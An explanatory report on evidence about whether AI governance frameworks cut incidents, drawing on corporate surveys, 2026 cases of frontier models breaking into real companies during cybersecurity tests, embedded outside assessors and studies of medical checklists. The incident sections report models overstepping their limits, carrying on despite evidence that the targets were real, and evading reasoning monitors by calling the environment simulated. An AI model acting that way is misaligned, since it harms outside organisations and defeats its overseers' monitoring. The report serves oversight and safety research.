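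A university survey raises less concern about sponsor bias but shares most of these problems. In early 2023, Ohio State University's Program on Data and Governance emailed data-governance officials at US companies and received 75 completed questionnaires, mostly from large firms. *Responsible AI practices help companies create value* (Grabmeier, 2024) reports that nearly 40% of respondents said their company got "a lot" or "a great deal" of value from responsible AI management. Another 38% said it got a moderate amount, and nobody said it got none. Respondents ranked product quality as the area that benefited most, ahead of legal risk.

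Better product quality could mean fewer failures, but the survey had no question about how quality had improved. Dennis Hirsch, one of its leaders, thinks governance promotes innovation and helps companies meet customers' expectations. The respondents were also rating work that many of them presumably did for a living, and officials with a failing programme had less reason to reply. Hirsch expects respondents in a broader sample would be less enthusiastic.

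### When almost every company has a policy

In September 2026, EY's US firm released a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies. EY (2026) warned that the companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. According to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* by Neely (2026), a governance adviser, 98% of the companies had a formal AI governance policy, and 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects.

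If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 34% of the companies had both a policy and a harmful incident. This doesn't show that policies fail, because those companies might have had more incidents without one. Testing that would require comparing companies with and without a policy, but only 2% of the 202 companies, or about four, had none. Even if none of those four had a harmful incident, that would be weak evidence, because at a true rate of 36% it would happen by chance about one time in six (0.64⁴ ≈ 0.17).

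Other surveys do find companies without policies. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* reports that, in a survey of more than 200 professionals, 43% of organisations had a policy. But researchers can't simply combine that sample with EY's, because EY surveyed only very large public companies and company size distorts such comparisons.

Large companies differ more in what they can do than in what they have written down. In the EY survey, 26% said they couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems. (An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending emails or making payments.) The incident rates of these roughly 53 companies could be compared with those of the other 149, but the companies with the weakest controls could report the fewest incidents because they detect fewer of them.

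### Governance that follows an incident

An October 2026 survey by IBM, which sells AI governance software, shows that incidents can also cause companies to adopt governance. Censuswide, a polling firm, questioned 3,221 executives for IBM between 14 and 24 September. They worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026).

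According to IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 80% of the enterprises surveyed said an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. The question covered failures by AI agents, exposed data, wrong decisions and security breaches. Of the organisations with such an incident, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

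In a group of 100 such companies, 80 would have had an incident and 32 would have changed their governance because of it. If none of the other 68 changed their governance, all 32 companies with new governance would have had an incident that year, compared with 48 of the other 68, or 71%. A single questionnaire covering both incidents and governance changes would therefore show a higher incident rate at the companies that had just strengthened their governance, even if the changes worked very well from the next day on.

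Selection works in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger in any of these surveys. Researchers could start by asking when each company adopted its framework and when each incident happened, then counting only the incidents after adoption.

IBM's 80% also depends on how well companies report incidents internally, because it includes only incidents that reached senior leaders. A company with good internal reporting will pass more of them up. Companies outside the 40% may still have responded to their incidents, for example by repairing a faulty loan model without changing their governance policy.

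### Controls on AI agents

Security surveys cover more specific controls. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm EMA of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. It found that 65% of enterprises had seen an agent go beyond its intended task. Only 33% limited agents to the access they needed for their work, a practice known as least privilege, although 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary.

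SecurityBrief UK writes that the mismatch between confidence and practice "is already showing up in incidents", but the totals can't establish this. If agents had overstepped at 65% of companies with least privilege and 65% of those without it, the overall rate would be 65% and least privilege would make no difference. The overall rate could also be 65% if agents had overstepped at 40% of companies with least privilege and 77% of those without it, in which case least privilege would make a large difference.

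EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders and compared organisations with and without controls. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reported the results in December 2026. Only 6% of organisations had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Among organisations that had seen an agent do something wrong, 77% of those with these controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest.

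This is closer to a measure of failures than EY's earlier count of risks, and it concerns controls that companies say they run. About 105 organisations had the full set. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap unless very few of them had seen a wrong action.

However, the number of wrong actions could explain this gap, because an organisation with more of them to stop is less likely to stop them all. If every organisation stops each wrong action with a probability of 94%, the chance of stopping them all is 78% with four (0.94⁴) and 61% with eight (0.94⁸). That difference is almost exactly the gap in the survey, even though the calculation assumes equally good controls in both groups.

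Organisations with full controls may not have had fewer errors to stop. They were more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54% against 33%), which suggests that they give agents more to do. If so, the comparison may understate how well their controls work. It would also mean that riskier uses offset some of the safety gained from better controls.

The detection effect could distort this comparison in either direction, because an organisation with poor monitoring may learn of an error too late to stop it, or never learn of it. Almost every organisation (99%) reported at least one agent problem or near miss that needed attention, but EY didn't ask how serious these were, so a wrongly formatted invoice could count alongside a large unauthorised payment.

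### Skipping the process to meet a deadline

Surveys are more useful for showing whether companies follow their own rules. In EY's September 2026 survey, 47% of decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). Since 98% had a policy, at least 45% had one and bypassed governance anyway, so the policy was symbolic compliance for those launches.

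The figure doesn't show how often this happens, because a company that skipped one review in fifty counts the same as one that skips them all. Still, executives have little to gain from admitting that their company broke its own rules, so this answer is probably more reliable than their claims to have good governance. The true share may be higher, because executives don't hear about every shortcut.

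Other surveys find strong pressure to launch. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (March 2026) reports that 85% of technology leaders put getting to market quickly ahead of exhaustive vetting, and that 52% of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. Shadow AI Watch describes a study of 3,700 decision-makers for Trend Micro, a security company, in which 67% had felt pressure to approve AI projects despite security concerns.

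IBM asked executives what their organisation does when it wants to deploy AI before its governance is ready. In response, 33% said they delay deployment and 56% said they go ahead within agreed risk limits. Going ahead doesn't necessarily break the rules. For example, a bank might launch a loan model for small loans only, with a person checking every refusal, while it finishes its remaining tests. Whether such limits are sensible caution or an excuse to deploy early depends on who set them and whether anyone enforces them.

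### Reviews that find problems

The most encouraging figure in these surveys comes from EY's September survey. Neely reports that 92% of the organisations that put deployments through an assurance review (a formal examination of an AI system or its controls) "surfaced problems", and that the reviews went on to change deployment decisions. If so, governance affected what these companies did rather than only producing documents.

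The 92% seems to count organisations rather than reviews, which makes it less impressive. If a company carries out 20 reviews a year and each has a 12% chance of finding a problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. So the figure could mean that nearly every review finds a problem, or that about one in eight does.

The severity of the problems the reviewers found also matters, because a problem could be a missing signature or a model that rejects creditworthy pensioners. EY sells assurance services, so it benefits if companies believe that reviews usually find something. Neely gives no number for how many launches the reviews delayed, changed or stopped.

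Two other surveys suggest that reviews have some effect on daily work. In August 2026, Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* reported that 26% of business executives surveyed said an audit had caught such a mistake. If those mistakes were already public, the audits came too late to prevent them but may have stopped them from continuing. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. A delay can mean that engineers were fixing a fault, but it can also mean that paperwork was waiting to be processed.

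These answers are decent evidence that governance changes practice at some large companies. But none of the surveys followed the reviewed systems after launch, so the answers don't show whether fewer people were harmed.

Companies that admit to taking shortcuts could help fill this gap. A company that reviewed some launches but not others has its own comparison group, with the same managers and the same policy. If 10% of reviewed launches and 20% of unreviewed ones caused a serious problem within six months, a study would need about 200 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 95 companies in EY's September survey had bypassed governance, so two or three launches of each kind from each company would be enough.

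A comparison of reviewed and unreviewed launches would be imperfect because teams skip reviews when they are in a hurry, and a rushed launch may go wrong even if it was reviewed. Researchers would therefore need to record how tight each deadline was and compare launches under similar pressure. They would also have to test both groups of systems themselves.

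## Case reports from frontier AI companies

Some of the companies with the most detailed safety frameworks publish much more about their failures than executives disclose in any survey. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic has published the most detail about which checks failed and who noticed.

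These few cases can't show whether frameworks make incidents rarer. All four companies had written frameworks, and developers that look less hard or disclose less may have had similar incidents that never became public. Unusually, Anthropic's first review included the total number of test runs. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were repeats of the same exercise, and without an equivalent figure from a developer that has no framework, nobody can tell whether that rate is high or low.

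### Break-ins that nobody noticed

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later, and within another day it had found the three incidents it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well the model can carry out cyberattacks to determine what safeguards it needs. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the exercises that went wrong. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in the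 released products.

A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four.

| Model | What happened outside the test | What the model did when there were signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model got into a security company's infrastructure | Carried on, while its written reasoning described the environment as simulated |
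| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It entered the systems of a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data | Carried on, although its reasoning identified the company as real |
| Internal research model | It broke into one company's application | Stopped once its reasoning had identified the target as real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort the task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |

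The earliest incident dates from January, so the problem went unnoticed for about six months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. The software repository's own security systems did catch the malicious package and removed it after about an hour.

Anthropic missed the fourth incident at first because the AI agent it used for the search skipped a set of transcripts. Staff found these transcripts while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

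Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their AI models during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### The missing checks

Anthropic acknowledged a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had relied mostly on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had properly verified that the machines were offline before the tests began. For most tests, Anthropic only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

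From April, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, which it fixed before using them again. These measures were expensive and changed what the company did in practice, but the security work overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

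Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models gave no warning of behaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits.

Certification would not obviously have helped. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that its AI management system had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which should still have been valid when the incidents happened. The standard includes controls on how a company divides responsibilities with its suppliers and partners, which is where Anthropic and Irregular went wrong. But a certificate covers only the activities named in its scope, and one for commercial products might not cover research tests. Even if it had covered these evaluations, an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had a process for managing suppliers without checking whether one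 supplier's machines were online.

Anthropic responded partly by writing what amounts to a checklist. Every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now has to commit to a set of practices. Before an evaluation, the tester should:

- verify that the environment has no internet access, unless the test requires it
- have the model look for ways out under close supervision
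- confirm that the exercise is solvable
- state which systems and actions are off limits

During the run, a monitor should stop the test if the model exceeds those limits. All of these steps cost little compared with a break-in, and at least two of them address faults that contributed to the incidents.

It's too early to tell whether the new practices have reduced incidents, but Anthropic has tested some of the related safeguards. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled them. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Good results on past incidents may not carry over to new ones, which is also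 a concern with the facial-analysis results, since those companies knew which photos they would be tested on.

### What the frameworks contributed

One reading of these events is that the frameworks missed an ordinary error. McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, takes roughly this view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He treats the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic as containment failures that decades-old security basics could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

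Ordinary error explains only part of what happened. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that the systems were real. The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, because it usually kept attacking when researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the same test. In a separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

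On the second reading, the frameworks worked, because they produced the review and the disclosure. A company with no safety staff and no stored transcripts could not have checked 141,006 runs in two days. It might also not have disclosed the attacks, since the victims didn't know about them. But although the transcripts had been available for months, Anthropic began the review because OpenAI had published its incident, not because of Anthropic's own monitoring.

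These events are better evidence for incident reporting than for frameworks as a whole. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find and close a gap that its own safety work had missed. Reporting rules are meant to produce this kind of learning between companies. However, Anthropic published voluntarily, and nobody knows how many developers read the same disclosure and didn't check.

The revised explanation also matters for research that uses public incident reports. A researcher who classified the causes in August would have recorded a misconfigured test, then had to add misaligned behaviour in September.

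### Whether companies keep their commitments

A framework can only reduce incidents if the company follows it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, using the companies' public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero can mean that a company does nothing to protect its weights or that it publishes nothing about how it does so, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private.

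The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The panel considers public documents and any answers companies give to a questionnaire, so some of the evidence is self-reported. The questionnaire, *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), invites companies to "showcase additional information" about their practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D.

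Neither project tested whether companies with high scores go on to have fewer incidents. All four of those companies had at least one break-in, whatever their grade, so the break-ins don't answer the question. To validate the grades, researchers would need to know how many tests each company ran and how thoroughly it searched the results.

Outside reviewers can examine a particular judgement more closely than a scorecard allows. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), which had access to some non-public material, concluded in its original review that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

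METR also reviewed the next report, published in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Crossing such a threshold is supposed to lead a company to take more precautions, so a company that decides for itself whether it has crossed one has a lot of discretion to avoid those precautions.

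### Outside assessors move in

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. One reason is that testing a finished model comes too late for some failures. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or undermine the people who oversee them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in being hired for this work, but its argument also fits the Anthropic incidents, which happened before release.

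Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news story, that the six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

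A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its assessors have narrower assignments.

| Assessor | Company | Team and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors |
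| Transluce | OpenAI | An on-site team for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |

The Apollo terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the Transluce terms from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, although it may satisfy a weaker commitment OpenAI made under an accord with the White House.

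On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models act against users or whether safeguards would detect it if they did. The public knows this because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo explain the limits of its work. Without that agreement, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

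Anthropic's arrangement with METR also has problems. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews to study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one it described in October.

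A committee of the British parliament then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to share the redacted material, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore have to trust both METR's judgement and its honesty.

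Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against treating METR as a meaningful check on the company. He points out that METR has few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR discloses the ties itself and took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. It has also contradicted Anthropic in public more than once, which counts against the idea that it is captured. The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement is harder to answer, because it could dismiss METR after a critical report, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

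### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said it fired them because an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

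The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for mishandling confidential material, even if the person meant well. But if other employees conclude, rightly or wrongly, that a frank conversation with an assessor could get them fired, assessors will hear less, and their reports could be more favorable to the company for that reason alone. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors, published five weeks later, include a section on discussions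 with employees.

### Evidence the assessors could produce

Outsiders have established facts that a company's first disclosure of an incident left open. METR spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that some 700 took part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so an assessor who reads only the transcripts could miss part of what happened.

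Embedded assessors could also help with the detection effect by estimating how many incidents a company misses. If they searched the same records separately, without knowing what the company had found, they could borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (found by the company × found by the assessors) ÷ found by both

Suppose the company finds 20 incidents, the assessors find 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if the same incidents are easy for both to find. Anthropic's two searches in 2026 found three incidents and then four, with three in common, which would suggest a total of four. But the company knew about all four before the second search and used AI for both searches, so whatever caused the first search to miss incidents could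 also have affected the second.

Assessors could also test the monitors directly. METR lists a three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, where one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. If assessors staged 50 harmless escapes each quarter, they could measure how often the monitors catch them. Suppose the monitors catch 30 of the 50 in one quarter and 45 in the next, while the company's recorded incidents rise from six to nine. Dividing by the detection rate gives ten actual incidents in each quarter (6 ÷ 0.6 and 9 ÷ 0.9), so better monitoring would explain the whole rise.

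To learn whether a framework reduces incidents, assessors would have to repeat these measurements at several companies before and after each company changes its safety practices. This seems feasible, because METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Companies would also have to let assessors publish the number of incidents, the number of test runs and the share of staged escapes that the monitors caught. Those numbers would help competitors much less than the research data that Anthropic redacted.

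## Evidence from older safety fields

Nobody has yet compared failures at several AI companies before and after they adopt a framework, but researchers in medicine, workplace safety and pollution control have made similar comparisons for years, using fairly complete records of deaths, injuries and emissions. In a few studies, a lottery decided which workplaces were inspected or which factories got a new kind of auditor. Inspections and independent auditors reduced harm in these studies, while checklists and voluntary codes have had less consistent results.

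### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) produced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. At each stop they confirm basic points aloud, such as the patient's name, the site of the operation, and whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to Canada. Deaths fell by almost half, and hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. Ontario's government then told its hospitals that from July 2010 they would have to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and all of them soon had one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety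 Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes before and after 101 of these hospitals introduced a checklist and found almost no change.

| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) |
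| Help with the checklist | A local leader, training and a visit from the research team | Varied by hospital, with no team training required |
| Evidence that staff used it | Researchers tracked six safety steps | Hospitals' own reports, nearly all close to 100% |

The pilot resembles a trial of a pre-release checklist at a few AI companies that agreed to take part and had help from researchers. Ontario's experience is closer to a government telling a whole industry to use one. An important difference is that a hospital learns within days or weeks whether a patient died, while a bank may never learn that its model refused a creditworthy applicant.

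### Why the two studies disagree

One explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the checklist without using it. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Gawande, who helped develop the checklist and co-wrote the first study, compares the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody checked whether the patients took the drug. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the list was probably "not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. He cited British observers who found that teams complied with the checks before surgery 55% of the time and with those after it 9%.

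More recent evidence makes this plausible. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) compared staff records with video of 212 procedures at one hospital. Staff recorded 95.5% of the items in the pause before the first cut as done, but the video showed them doing only 46.8%. An auditor who read only the forms would have found almost full compliance. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the pause.

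Gawande also objects that three months is too short a time to judge the checklist. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the Ontario researchers left a gap after each hospital introduced its checklist, counted operations in months four to six, and found similar results with longer and shorter periods. The objection should also apply to Haynes's pilot, which started counting in the first week of use and aimed to finish at each hospital within three months, though three hospitals needed longer. Gawande replies that change comes more slowly in a large programme than in a few operating rooms with keen leaders. At US veterans' hospitals, for example, deaths took about three months to start falling.

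The Ontario study was too small to reliably detect a modest effect, as the objection says, but easily large enough to detect one like the pilot's. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% with 80% power would take about 294,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as the study had. If that fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which is an important benefit. The study's 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out anything close to a halving.

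The other explanation is that the first result overstated the checklist's effect. In the 2019 debate *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach and Dimick called the effect implausibly large, since modern hospitals already required most of the steps and nobody had shown that any one of them reduces surgical deaths by itself. The pilot had no control group, and its staff knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful. The result also rests on a small number of deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist was introduced and 32 after.

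The pilot's results at individual hospitals give mixed evidence that the checklist itself worked. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, and overall complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, as one would expect if the checklist worked. At another, staff completed all six tracked steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. That fall might be explained by the new team briefings, which nobody measured, by closer attention from staff who knew they were in a study, or by luck.

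Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already slightly lower than the pilot's rate with the checklist, partly because 61% of the Ontario patients went home the same day. In the pilot, the death rate clearly fell only at the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. The fall from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four hospitals in rich countries could have been chance.

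### What later studies of the checklist found

On the other side of the 2019 debate, Haynes and Gawande pointed to Scotland, where a carefully supported programme over several years coincided with a 39% fall in surgical deaths. There was no such fall among patients who didn't have surgery, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme.

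Urbach and Dimick attribute the South Carolina result to selection. Deaths did not fall statewide, and the hospitals that finished a demanding voluntary programme were probably the ones most able to improve anyway. Haynes and Gawande largely accept this but reply that motivated teams still need tools. Both sides could be right, in which case an AI checklist would help companies that already want to improve, but a law forcing it on the others would achieve little.

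Comparing patients within one hospital has a similar problem. At a Dutch hospital, patients whose team fully completed the checklist had much lower odds of dying than patients treated before it was introduced, while patients whose team skipped it had somewhat higher odds. Surgeons are more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is bleeding badly, so the higher odds may reflect the patient's condition more than the missing checklist. Similarly, rushed launches at an AI company could lead to both skipped checklists and more incidents, which would distort a comparison between completed and skipped checklists.

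de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, reviewed 25 studies of the checklist. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 and rose in one, and none of the four was in a rich country. Only four of the 25 studies had a control group observed at the same time. Two were randomised trials. The one in Norway found a large drop in complications (19.9% to 11.5%) but no significant drop in deaths. Urbach and Dimick criticise it for leaving out patients whose teams didn't use the checklist as intended, which removes much of the benefit of randomising.

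Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, don't settle the matter. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three that all favoured the checklist, but rated confidence in them "critically low" because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and how they checked whether unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. The underlying studies were also mostly observational.

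The surgical checklist probably does some good where staff often miss basic steps and use the list. Little of this evidence suggests that a government can halve deaths by requiring one. Researchers have studied this single page of 19 items for more than 15 years, with deaths as the outcome, and experts still disagree about the size of the effect. AI frameworks are much longer and vaguer, so one or two studies are unlikely to show conclusively whether they work.

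### Better practice without better outcomes

A later trial in India addressed the main complaint about the Ontario study by giving staff coaching. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, paired 120 health centres in Uttar Pradesh and randomly chose one of each pair to receive a childbirth checklist. Coaches visited each of those centres about 42 times over eight months. Observers watched nearly 5,000 births, and the researchers recorded first-week outcomes for more than 157,000 mothers and their babies.

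| | Checklist and coaching | No programme |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended practices done, after 2 months | 73% | 42% |
| Recommended practices done, after 12 months | 62% | 44% |
| Death or serious harm to mother or baby | 15.1% | 15.3% |

Practice improved a great deal in the trial, but harm hardly changed. The confidence interval runs from 17% less harm to 18% more, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Even so, the trial is the clearest example in any of these fields of why a change in practice shouldn't be treated as proof of a change in outcomes.

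Semrau and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some of the most important practices remained rare. Even with coaching, staff cleaned their hands properly in only 35% of births. Staff measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents seizures in women whose blood pressure is dangerously high. The programme supplied neither drugs nor clinical training, and some facilities may have lacked the skills to handle complications. A software company could end up in the same position if its checklist doubled the number of fairness tests but nobody had the time or the data to retrain the models that failed.

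In a follow-up analysis of 3,274 of the observed births, *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* reports that each extra practice staff completed was associated with 18% lower odds of the baby dying. This seems to conflict with the trial's result, possibly because staff complete fewer routine steps when a birth is already going badly. The randomised comparison is the better guide to what the programme achieved.

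The parallel with AI is weaker on the causes of harm. Many deaths in Uttar Pradesh depended on things the health centres couldn't control, such as the mother's nutrition or the quality of the hospital that took difficult cases. A company has far more control over how its own model behaves, so better testing might achieve more in AI than it did in these centres.

Narrower checklists have sometimes done much better. Hospitals in Michigan used one as part of a programme against bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes that carry drugs into a vein. The average rate at 108 intensive-care units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. These figures compare rates before and after the whole programme, so they don't isolate the checklist's effect. But the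 checklist targeted one kind of harm whose causes doctors understood well. The closest equivalent in AI is checking that a test machine is offline before running a model with hacking skills on it.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

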